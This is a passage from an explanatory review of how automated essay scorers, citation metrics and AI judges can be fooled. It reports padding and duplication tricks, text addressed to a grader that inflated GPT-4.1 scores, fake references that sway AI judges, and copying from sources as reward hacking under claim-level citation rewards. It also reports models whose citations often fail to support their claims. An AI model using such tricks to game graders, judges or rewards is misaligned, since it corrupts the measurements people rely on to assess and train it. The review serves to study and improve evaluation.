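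The same trick can also affect programs differently. Cahill and colleagues summarize a 2014 study in which Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source programs for scoring short answers by making answers longer, reusing words from the question and adding general academic vocabulary. Some of these simple changes had a large effect on scores, but susceptibility varied greatly between programs. Higgins and Heilman concluded that a program's design alone is not enough to predict how susceptible it is, so developers have to try the tricks on it.

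### Scorers built on language models

Newer scorers use transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Transformers process words in context, so they might be harder to fool than a formula that counts long words. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, tested this at ETS with DeBERTa, a fairly small transformer that they trained on 15,528 argumentative essays by school students. On ordinary essays it agreed very well with human raters, with a weighted kappa of 0.87 (a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements more heavily).

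They then altered 10,356 other essays. Adding ten words typical of high-scoring essays slightly lowered the average score, as did adding a paragraph of impressive but empty sentences. Scrambling all the words lowered it by 2.10 points on the 1-to-6 scale. A BABEL-style trick would therefore probably have worked less well than it did with e-rater. But pasting in a second copy of the essay raised the average score by 0.93 points, and a third copy brought the gain to 1.28. With one extra copy, nearly 80% of the essays gained at least a point. Shuffling the paragraphs made almost no difference, which suggests that the model made little use of the order of the argument.

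The 2001 trick of repeating paragraphs still worked 24 years later on a far more sophisticated model. Ravindran and Choi acknowledge that a simple check for repeated text would stop it, but no one could have known from the model's high agreement with human raters that the check was needed.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, got a different result with a scorer that uses GPT-5 models. The language model checks each answer for features such as signs of collaboration, and a regression formula turns them into a score from 1 to 5. Students read about a situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and say what the people involved should do. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers and scored them again. They report the effects as Cohen's d, which is roughly the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

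Duplicating an answer lowered its score a little (d = −0.24). Restating the situation made answers 77% longer on average but had practically no effect on scores. Adding one stock sentence about approaching the situation in a respectful and non-judgmental way raised scores slightly (d = 0.16). The table shows the changes in points.

| Change to the text | Ravindran and Choi: essays, scale 1–6 | Walsh and Ivan: short answers, scale 1–5 |
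|---|---|---|
| Whole text repeated once | +0.93 | −0.29 |
| Whole text repeated twice | +1.28 | Not tested |
| Empty but impressive paragraph added | −0.05 | Not tested |
| Situation restated | Not tested | +0.01 |
| Stock sentence added | Not tested | +0.17 |
| Answer moved to a question on another skill | Not tested | −1.42 |
| Answer moved to another question on the same skill | Not tested | −0.73 |

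The contrast in the first row is encouraging for scorers based on large language models, but the two studies differ in more than the model. Walsh and Ivan studied a test of personal and professional skills, not a writing exam. They designed the scorer to ignore writing quality, and changing up to 30% of the characters at random had little effect on scores. The answers averaged only 54 words, so a duplicated answer was still shorter than most essays. Walsh and Ivan also work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they examined only their own system.

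Their results for misplaced answers are less reassuring than the averages suggest. When they paired answers with questions about a different skill, only 35% received the minimum score of 1. When they used another question about the same skill, only 13% did. A student who had memorized a good answer about teamwork could still get some points by using it for the wrong teamwork question.

Other recent tests have had mixed results. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), a language model's overall scores correlated less strongly with essay length than human scores did. The paper treats this as the model avoiding a human bias. That may be right, but the human preference for longer essays could be partly justified, since longer essays often say more.

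Style can still affect scores a great deal. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that informal language lowered essay scores by an average of 1.90 points out of 10 with a LLaMA model and 1.20 with a Qwen model. Grammar errors lowered them less, by 0.60 and 0.30 points. Almost two points is a lot if the score is meant to measure the argument, though an examiner might fairly deduct something for informality in a formal essay.

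Language models also have a weakness that e-rater's formula did not, because they follow instructions. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found that text addressed to the grader raised GPT-4.1's scores for 100 school essays by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

A detailed rubric may not separate these influences. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, studied 25 open models as they scored English exam responses. They found patterns of internal activity associated with criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, then strengthened one pattern at a time. If the models judged the criteria separately, strengthening the grammar pattern should have affected the score of a response with damaged grammar more than strengthening other patterns did. But strengthening the vocabulary pattern moved the score almost as much.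 The models were fairly small and had not been trained to follow instructions, so commercial graders may behave differently.

### Machine scoring in high-stakes exams

The harm an inflated machine score can do depends on how the exam uses it. In 2014, according to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS used e-rater only to check the human rater of a GRE essay. If the two scores disagreed, a second person read the essay, and the final score came from the human raters alone. By 2020, the ETS website, as quoted by Perelman, described a different rule. If the human and e-rater scores closely agreed, ETS averaged them. Otherwise, a second person scored the essay, and ETS averaged the two human scores.

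BABEL essays would fail under both rules, because a human rater would score them very low and the disagreement with e-rater would bring in a second human rater. Under the averaging rule, however, e-rater could raise the final score of a sincere but padded essay by half the difference between the machine and human scores, if the two were close enough to count as agreeing.

ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores*, the current guide for test takers, confirms that GRE essays still receive an e-rater score but does not explain how ETS combines it with human scores. Content experts also review every response, as do analysts using software that detects similar essays. These reviews could catch some of the memorized passages that worried Perelman.

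Other exam providers also limit the machine's role in scoring. Huang and colleagues report that some leave the final score to human raters, while others use formulas based on features that people have defined. The Duolingo English Test uses language models, but each model's rating can affect the total only through one component of writing ability. Its developers argue that letting a neural network score the whole essay directly "cedes both control and verifiability". Australian authorities planned to use automated scoring for schoolchildren's national writing tests, but by 2018 they had postponed it indefinitely.

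Students can now use generative AI instead of BABEL to produce text with the right surface features. Hao (2026), in *AI-assisted Writing*, describes an ETS study of GRE essays written by generative AI. The AI essays did better than human essays on language features such as grammar and organization, even when their ideas were limited, and e-rater gave them higher scores than human raters did. Unlike BABEL's essays, they make sense, so a check for unrelated words would do little to detect them.

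Hao argues that e-rater is not flawed and that AI has changed the assumptions behind it. That is too generous to e-rater, since people in the 2001 study had already written essays with good language but poor reasoning. AI now lets anyone do this in seconds. Hao expects the problem mainly in unsupervised assignments, because exam centres can block access to AI tools, and wants future scoring systems to give more weight to evidence and reasoning.

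## Do more citations mean better-supported claims?

Hao recommends making scores depend more on evidence. A test designer who wants to do this might start by counting citations, which would work if texts with more citations also had better-supported claims.

### Citation recall and citation precision

In 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four AI search engines, and calculated citation recall and precision as follows:

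citation recall = claims that their citations fully support ÷ claims that need support

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" treats almost every statement about the world as needing support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may be news to another. It defines citation recall as the share of these statements that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision as the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. An answer that cited every page on the internet after each statement would probably have high recall, but its precision would be close to zero. The four search engines tested averaged 51.5% for recall and 74.5% for precision. Those systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the definitions.

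Liu and colleagues count a source that supports only part of a sentence towards precision only if the cited sources together support the whole sentence and no single one does so alone. For example, if a sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites one source for each half, both sources count.

The 100-word paragraph about street trees has six sentences and three citations. We count the first four sentences as factual claims that need support and the last two as advice and opinion. The opening claim, that street trees are a cheap way to cool a city, has no citation. Marsh (2014) measured pavements, not the air, so it does not fully support the claim about air temperature. Okoro (2018) and Lindqvist (2020) fully support the sentences that cite them.

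The writer now tries to make the paragraph look better researched. They cite a planning handbook in the opening sentence, though the handbook doesn't discuss temperature. They also replace the advice to budget for care with a claim that street trees raise house prices by 10%, citing two studies that never mention house prices.

| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 6 | 6 |
| Citations | 3 | 6 |
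| Citation density | 0.5 per sentence | 1.0 per sentence |
| Claims that need support | 4 | 5 |
| Claims with full support | 2 | 2 |
| Citation recall | 2 ÷ 4 = 50% | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |
| Citation precision | 2 ÷ 3 = 67% | 2 ÷ 6 = 33% |

Citation density has doubled, while recall and precision have both fallen. Recall fell only because of the new claim about house prices. If the writer had only added three irrelevant citations to the original sentences, precision would still have dropped to 33%, but recall would have stayed at 50%, because an irrelevant source doesn't cancel the support from Okoro and Lindqvist.

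### Working links and unsupported claims

In May 2026, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested how well the citations of 14 language models held up. The researchers, who work at the consulting firm PwC, took 130 research questions from two public benchmarks. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links to its sources. A program then split the report into sentences, paired each sentence with the pages it cited, downloaded the pages and put every pair through three checks:

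- **The link works.** The page loads, instead of returning an error or a paywall.
- **The page is relevant.** An AI judge decides whether the page is about the same topic as the sentence.
- **The page supports the sentence.** An AI judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The pair fails if the page contradicts the sentence, omits the fact or leaves it uncertain.

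Onweller and colleagues call the last check factual accuracy. "Support" is a better word, because a true sentence fails if the cited page doesn't contain the fact. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
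| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google passed the link check more than 94% of the time and the relevance check more than 80% of the time, but they passed the support check only 39% to 77% of the time. Among these 11, GPT-5 Mini ranked second for working links and last for support. A reader who clicks on a link and sees a page about the right topic would usually notice nothing wrong. The three open models produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

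The method may understate support. When a citation ends a passage, the program also applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, although it may belong only to the last one. The judge also checks only one page at a time, so the sentence about cycling would probably fail twice, once for each source, although Liu and colleagues would count it as fully supported.

The judge may also have missed evidence because it saw only part of a source. For the relevance check, it received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words. The paper mentions no such limit for the support check, but in its outline of the procedure both checks receive the same page content. If the limit did apply, the judge would have counted a figure in the middle of a long report as missing.

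The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they don't report how often they agreed with it. Each model may also have answered only part of the 130-question set, because success rates such as 16.7%, 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions but fit 30 exactly. The percentages are best read as rough estimates, but they still show that a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

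### More searching and more citing

Onweller and colleagues also claim that models which cite more are less accurate. OpenAI's models produced the most citations, and their support rates ranged from 39% to 59%, compared with 52% to 77% for Anthropic's. They suggest that a model drawing on more passages is more likely to mix up which passage each fact came from.

This comparison is observational, and the companies' models differ in training and writing style, either of which could affect support. The pattern is also imperfect: the paper places Google in the middle, but Google's two models averaged about 47%, slightly below the average of about 50% for OpenAI's four. The paper doesn't list the number of citations for each model, so readers can't check whether the models that cited more within each company were less accurate.

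A second experiment is more informative because it changed only the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, and kept the model the same. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each wrote reports under different limits. The table shows how often the cited page supported the sentence that cited it.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
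| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout, so a grader that used only those two easier checks would have missed the decline. Support scores were high at two calls, so the support check was not impossibly strict.

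Onweller and colleagues plausibly attribute the decline to information overload. But the experiment varied how much the models searched, not how much they cited, and the reports probably changed in other ways too. After two searches, a model may have only a few simple facts to state. After 150, it may write sentences that combine several sources, which a page-by-page check is more likely to mark as unsupported.

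The size of the decline is also uncertain, since the paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. Most of GPT-5.4's fall came in two steps, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150. In the main comparison, where the frontier models made at least 73 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%, higher than its score at any limit of 10 or more. There is fairly good evidence that more searching lowers support, but much weaker evidence that more citing does.

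*DeepSurvey* offers a cleaner comparison of citation density, because the three systems in it used the same language model to write their surveys:

| System | Citations per sentence | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSurvey | 0.249 | 0.440 | 0.342 |
| DeepSurvey | 0.287 | 0.630 | 0.569 |
| SurveyForge | 0.307 | 0.503 | 0.421 |

SurveyForge had the highest density but lower recall and precision than DeepSurvey. AutoSurvey had the lowest density and the worst results, so extra citations don't necessarily explain SurveyForge's lower scores. DeepSurvey and SurveyForge also differ by only about one citation in every 50 sentences, but their recall differs by almost 13 percentage points. *DeepSurvey* concludes that recall depends on matching sources to claims, not on how many citations there are.

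A comparison of two versions of the system gives this conclusion some support. When the researchers replaced DeepSurvey's literature search with a lookup in a fixed database, recall fell from 0.630 to 0.447 and precision from 0.569 to 0.406. Finding the right papers evidently mattered a great deal, though the paper doesn't report whether citation density also changed.

*DeepSurvey* defines recall more narrowly than Liu and colleagues do, counting only claims that have a citation. The original street-tree paragraph would score 67% instead of 50%, because its uncited opening claim would be excluded. *DeepSurvey* argues that a lower citation density would reduce recall by leaving claims unsupported, but under its own formula, a claim without a citation does not lower recall.

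The results also depend on which model is the judge. The main judge, MiMo-V2.5, gave SurveyForge higher recall than AutoSurvey. GPT-5-mini gave AutoSurvey higher recall (0.571 versus 0.462), as did Gemini 3 Flash (0.489 versus 0.312). DeepSurvey came first with every judge, but it is unclear which of the other two had better-supported claims.

### Incomplete databases and small samples

A checker can also mismeasure accuracy if its citation database is incomplete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) demonstrates this with Ukrainian law. Four language models answered 100 legal questions, and a program checked every article of law they cited against a database of citations from real court decisions. The score was the share of cited articles found in the database.

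The same answers, checked by the same method, scored higher against a larger database. In May 2026 the database held about 467,000 citation records, and the models scored between 0.791 and 0.855, so they seemed to have invented 15% to 21% of their citations. Ten weeks later, a new version held 331 million records, and the scores were between 0.989 and 0.999.

The small database lacked whole chapters of law. In one answer about customs violations, LEX Chat (a fifth system, which runs on the website of Ovcharov's company) cited Articles 461 to 466 of the Customs Code, the chapter on that subject, and the program flagged all six as invented. The program flagged 54 different LEX Chat citations in total, and a separate register of legislation showed that all 54 articles exist.

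With the large database, the program flagged only four citations across all the systems. Two were invented: Article 393 of the Housing Code, which ends at Article 193, and Article 1522 of the Civil Code, which ends at Article 1308. One was a real article that no court decision in the database had cited. Ovcharov could not classify the last, an article of the Labour Code that parliament may have repealed.

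The study also shows how little a correlation between density and accuracy can mean when it covers only a few systems:

| System | Citations per answer | Score with small database | Score with large database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.8 | 0.855 | 0.997 |
| Mistral Pixtral Large | 4.2 | 0.823 | 0.998 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 3.9 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 3.6 | 0.791 | 0.989 |
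| LEX Chat | 2.9 | 0.873 | 1.000 |

With the small database, citations per answer are almost uncorrelated with score across all five systems (−0.12), but strongly correlated when LEX Chat is excluded (+0.96). Excluding it makes sense because it searches the same court decisions that supplied the checker's database. However, four systems are too few to establish a correlation, and with the large database the systems barely differ in accuracy.

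An earlier version of the paper reported −0.12 as if it described the four independent models. Ovcharov's new version corrects this and estimates how much the scores would vary with a different sample of questions. By that test, no two of the four models differed reliably, whichever database the program used. The same caution applies to the three systems in *DeepSurvey* and the three large companies in the study by Onweller and colleagues.

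Even the large database shows only that an article of law exists, just as a working link shows only that a page exists. An answer could cite the real Article 461 for a rule it doesn't contain and still get full marks.

Evaluations of academic writing often use a human author's reference list as the standard, as the benchmark by Xie and colleagues does. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, had an AI judge rate 9,204 references from 250 computer science papers. The judge rated 51% of them at least moderately relevant, compared with 86% to 88% of the papers that the best automated systems picked. The human authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as those systems to cite themselves or a direct co-author.

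The judge had only the title and abstract of each cited paper, so it would tend to give low marks to a paper cited for a standard algorithm or a piece of software, even though those are good reasons to cite it. Sahu and colleagues don't conclude that the human lists are worse overall. But a system that omits a co-author's marginal paper would lose recall on such a benchmark without leaving any claim unsupported.

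### Rewards that check each claim

Developers can check during training whether a model's citations support its claims. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train DR Tulu, an open deep research agent. In this method, a model writes many answers and the training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score is a citation reward, which an AI judge calculates claim by claim.

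The judge gives each cited claim 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none. It also gives 1 if the cited passages are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. An uncited claim automatically gets 1 for relevance, but its support score is 0 if the judge thinks it needed a citation and 1 if it didn't. The two scores then go into the same formula that Liu and colleagues use to combine precision and recall:

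claim score = 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

If both scores are 0, the claim score is 0. The complete reward also checks whether the cited sources are among those the agent actually retrieved:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited sources that the agent retrieved

On the street-tree paragraph, this method works much better than counting citations. The opening sentence scores 0 because it lacks a citation it needs. The sentence citing Marsh scores 0.67 if the judge accepts partial support, and the other four score 1. The average is 0.78 and the reward 0.87, provided the sources are real and the writer retrieved them. The revised version has twice the citation density, but its claim about house prices scores 0, which lowers the average to 0.61 and the reward to 0.77.

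But if all three extra citations had gone next to Okoro's, the reward would probably have stayed at 0.87, even though density would still have doubled and precision would have fallen to 33%. The judge assesses all the passages cited for a claim together, so an irrelevant source can go unnoticed beside a relevant one. A report in which every sentence cites a retrieved but irrelevant page would still get 0.4.

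Copying is another way to score well, because a page fully supports any sentence taken from it word for word, even one that doesn't help answer the question. Liu and colleagues suspected that some search engines were already gaining recall and precision this way in 2023, with less fluent and less useful answers as a result. Shao and colleagues treat copying to raise citation precision as reward hacking. Their method adds new criteria during training, which can include penalties for such copying.

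*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts the same claim-by-claim reward for another agent. The judge's instructions may encourage copying, since they describe full support as a match in which parts of the statement and the source are "almost identical". The reward also brings back a small bonus for quantity, which grows until the report cites six different sources, and includes another for spreading citations through the text. A report with two sources, like the correct one about Antarctica, would get about 0.05 less than it would with six, even if it needed only two.

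Citations improved during training. On a benchmark of questions about scientific literature, Zhu and colleagues report that their agent's citation precision rose from 83.9% to 91.5% and its recall from 61.4% to 72.2%. DR Tulu made larger gains from a lower start, with precision rising from 65.3% to 88.6% and recall from 51.6% to 73.7%. But the citation reward may not have caused these gains. When Shao and colleagues continued one training run with and without the citation reward, the two versions performed about equally well. They attribute the overall gains to a separate reward, based on rubrics about the content of the answer.

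None of these citation rewards measures whether a source is right, or whether a well-supported claim answers the question. The report that named the Sahara as the largest desert would score very well, because its sources do state the facts it cites. The content rubric is meant to catch that mistake, and it makes up half of the total reward in Zhu and colleagues' system, compared with a fifth for citations.

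Researchers tested their rubrics on 750 reports by replacing three to five facts in each, such as names and dates, with plausible errors. The judge should have scored every original above its altered copy. It failed to do so for 46 reports (6.1%) when using rubrics built from evidence gathered in advance, and for 99 (13.2%) when using rubrics that a model wrote from the question and some search results.

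## Why do readers and AI judges reward citations that support nothing?

An AI-written answer can look well sourced even if the pages it cites don't support it, and nobody can tell without opening them. People who vote on AI answers rarely have a reason to check the pages, and AI judges often see only the answers. Both tend to favour the answer with more citations.

### Votes in Search Arena

Search Arena is a public website where two anonymous AI systems with web search answer the same question side by side, and the user can vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on 13 models over seven weeks and looked for features that correlated with winning.

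They used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning wins and losses into ratings. It gives each AI system a strength, and the gap between two strengths determines the chance of a win:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

If the gap is 0, each system has a 50% chance. To study citations, the researchers added a term to the gap:

gap = strength of A − strength of B + coefficient × (difference in number of citations, rescaled)

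The coefficient that best fit the votes, estimated together with the systems' strengths, was 0.209. A positive coefficient means that answers with more citations won more often than the strengths of the two systems would predict.

Miroyan and colleagues then asked whether it mattered what the citations supported. For about 800 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and had an AI model label each pair of claim and citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into an answer's chance of winning when it leads an otherwise equal answer by one unit on the rescaled measure, which is not the same as one citation.

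| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.285 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.273 | 57% |
| Claims with a contradicting citation | Not significantly different from 0 | About 50% |

Irrelevant citations were correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. If users had noticed when citations contradicted the claims, the coefficient for contradicting citations should have been clearly negative, but it wasn't. The 800 conversations may also have contained too few contradictions to estimate that coefficient precisely.

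On a 2026 conference poster, Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users are not sensitive to the relevance and quality of the cited sources. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows, and in their paper they describe the analysis as purely correlational. The regression uses counts of claims that have citations, so an answer that makes more claims will tend to have more supporting and more irrelevant citations. Users may have liked the extra information and ignored the citations. The label "irrelevant" also covers claims that go only slightly beyond the source, and a user who opened the page might have accepted them.

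Users did respond to the type of source. For the same number of citations, answers that cited technology sites such as Stack Overflow did slightly better (0.073) and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (−0.071). Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old to cover recent events. Users can see a website's name without opening the page, so these preferences fit the idea that people judge citations by what is visible in the answer.

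To show that citations themselves win votes, researchers need an experiment in which people see answers with and without added references. Guiming Hardy Chen and others ran experiments with fake references in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that these references swayed both human and AI judges.

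Even people whose job includes checking references often don't do so thoroughly. In a survey of researchers reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted pasting ready-made references into their papers without checking them. The same faulty reference to the machine-learning paper AugMix appeared in 16 papers at three conferences.

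### Fake references in tests of AI judges

To test an AI judge, researchers usually show it two answers to a question and record which one it picks. They then add a fake reference to one answer, change nothing else and ask again. Because the reference is fake, it gives the judge no good reason to pick that answer.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six AI judges by adding fake references to the worse of two answers. This was part of CALM, a set of tests for twelve biases. In one example, the question asks for the dot product of two vectors, and the worse answer reaches the correct result, 11, in clumsy prose. The altered version adds a reference to page 45 of an invented textbook, *Understanding Basic Arithmetic*. Other versions added an invented web address or quotation.

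AI judges sometimes change their verdict when given the same prompt twice. Ye and colleagues therefore also measured how often this happens. Subtracting that rate from the rate of changed verdicts when a reference is added gives a rough estimate of the reference's effect.

| Judge | Same verdict when asked again | Same verdict after a fake reference | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
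| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed 15% of its verdicts when a fake reference was added, but it changed almost as many without one. The fake reference clearly affected ChatGPT. Web addresses influenced the judges less than books and quotations did.

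In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues repeated the test with newer judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer judges had almost stopped favouring answers for their position in the prompt, but they reacted to fake references at least as strongly as the 2024 judges did.

Lukassen and colleagues also added the fake references to the better answers. The original test added them only to the worse answers, so a judge that simply distrusts fake references would have appeared to have good judgement. Adding them to the better answers reveals this bias, because the judge then makes mistakes.

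This mattered for typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. The typical one chose the better answer 66% of the time without the fake reference, 81% when the reference was on the worse answer, and 41% when it was on the better one. These models clearly favored the answer without the reference. The newer language models also changed verdicts when the reference was on the better answer, which suggests that they penalized it too, though some of those changes could have been toward the answer with the reference. Penalizing it may be reasonable, because some of the references were implausible and an answer with an invented source arguably deserves to lose.

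Citations that look plausible can lead an AI judge to prefer an answer even when its content is the same. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, took 200 answers to questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several articles. They made a second version of each answer with the same content plus a display of sources, such as article titles, citation markers or blocks of evidence. The judge could choose either version or call a tie, which was the right verdict. GPT-5.5 chose the version that displayed sources 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%.

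AI judges apparently reward citations that support nothing because such citations make an answer look sourced. Zhao and colleagues tested versions with only extra length, only the evidence text or only the names of sources. The full citations and the names of sources had the strongest effect, so the judges' preference for longer answers doesn't explain the result.

Citations mainly decided close comparisons. When one answer was plainly right and the other plainly wrong, the judges chose the right one at least 93% of the time, whichever had the citations. Close comparisons are common, though, because developers often use judges to compare two good systems or two drafts from the same model.

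### Cues missing from the judges' explanations

Many AI judges write a short explanation with each verdict, and a developer who looks there for the influence of citations will usually find them mentioned. Ye and colleagues found that judges openly favoured answers with references, even fake ones. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, almost every explanation for choosing a version with citations mentioned sources or citations, and many described that version as better supported, more verifiable or easier to trace. A developer who doesn't know that the two versions have the same content may well find such an explanation convincing.

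AI judges' explanations often omit other cues that influence their choices. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached labels such as "written by a human expert" to pairs of answers, then swapped the labels within each pair. On factual questions, swapping the labels "2025" and "1950" changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. Swapping "expert" and "unknown source" changed it by 18 points. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned either kind of label.

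Such cues appeared more often in Qwen3-235B's explanations, which mentioned the dates in 57% of cases for factual questions and labels about the writer's education in 76%. But they also mentioned labels about the writer's ethnicity in 46%, although swapping those labels moved the model's choices by only 3 points. An explanation can therefore omit a cue that changed the verdict and include one that made almost no difference.

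The study by Marioriyad and colleagues shows that developers can't rule out an effect of citations just because it is missing from a judge's explanation. The study doesn't establish that judges conceal such an effect, because it didn't test citations and its judges were older models.

### Telling real references from false ones

Some of these problems would disappear if AI judges could reliably recognize a bad reference. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model could search the web and had to classify 100 references from published papers, one at a time, as valid or invalid. Half were valid.

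Average accuracy was 38%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, with 56%, and it did so by rejecting almost everything, including all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4 came last with 27%.

Results this far below chance are strange, because reversing all of Claude Sonnet 4's answers would have given 73%. The references may have been unusually difficult. The invalid ones had all got past peer reviewers, and some in the wider collection were real papers with the wrong title, which a model that found the right paper might reasonably accept. Some of the valid ones may have been hard to find, since Xu and colleagues needed a long manual search to confirm many references in their collection. The test is good evidence that these models were poor reference checkers, but 38% is not a good estimate of how they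 would do on ordinary references.

A simpler program did much better at a related task. Xu and colleagues' checker looks up each reference's title in bibliographic databases and then on the web, and accepts the reference if it finds a close match. When they examined 800 of its decisions on AI-generated references, it was right about all 400 it had accepted and 392 of the 400 it had rejected. Like the models in the test, it checks only whether a source exists.

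Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested whether judges notice faults in the use of evidence. They took final reports by deep research agents and records of the agents' searches and reasoning, and had a language model introduce one small fault into each. In one report, the model swapped two citation markers, [6] and [7], so that each claim pointed to the other's source. In another, it changed the fertilizer selenate to selenite, a different compound. Two people checked that every altered version had the intended fault and that the original did not. Of the 472 resulting pairs of original and altered versions, 140 had faults in reasoning, 132 in the use of tools such as web search, and 200 in the final report.

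Fourteen judges scored the original and the altered version separately. A judge passed only if it gave the original a higher score.

| Part of the work | Best overall result | Best result on faults involving evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 45.7% (GPT-OSS-120B) | 38.0% (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| Use of tools | 54.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 51.9% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Final report | 47.5% (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 51.8% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |

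For tools, the last column covers wrong citations and facts that appeared in no retrieved source. Wang and colleagues conclude that judges are especially poor at verifying evidence, which fits the results for reasoning and, less strongly, those for tools. But in final reports, the best judge did slightly better on these faults than overall.

No judge reached 55% overall, but the test counts a tie as a failure, so a score near 50% doesn't show that a judge was guessing. The judges gave whole-number marks, for example from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and a small fault in a long report can leave every mark unchanged. Suppose a judge gives the two versions the same score in 50 pairs out of 100, prefers the original in 45 and prefers the faulty version in 5. It gets 45%, although it is right nine times out of ten when its scores differ. Qwen3-32B got 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs. Guessing would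 almost never produce that result, so most of its scores were probably ties.

The results therefore show that judges often overlook small faults, not that they often prefer faulty reports. Overlooking them is still a problem for someone who wants to know whether a report is sound. If swapping the two citation markers doesn't change the score, that reader can't detect the error from the score.

Judges in *Time to REFLECT* were most accurate when they read both versions together and reasoned step by step before choosing, even though a tie counted as a failure. These settings used more compute. Direct comparison helped because the judge could spot the changed sentence instead of having to notice an error in a single text. In ordinary use, there is usually no correct version to compare with.

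Scoring a report piece by piece with a rubric also helped, and it doesn't require a second version of the report. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on final reports from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Newer models may do better. But without the sources, even the best judge could detect swapped citation markers only if the titles in the reference list made the mistake obvious.

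### The case for rewarding citations

Citations are useful even before anyone reads the sources, because a reader who doubts a cited claim knows where to look and doesn't have to start from scratch. Someone choosing between two otherwise equal answers on Search Arena could sensibly pick the one that would be easier to check later.

Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about AI judges. GPT-5.5's preference for citations was a mistake if the task was only to decide which final answer was correct, because a list of sources is then a distraction. If the task also included showing where the answer came from, the preference was at least partly reasonable, provided that the citations were accurate.

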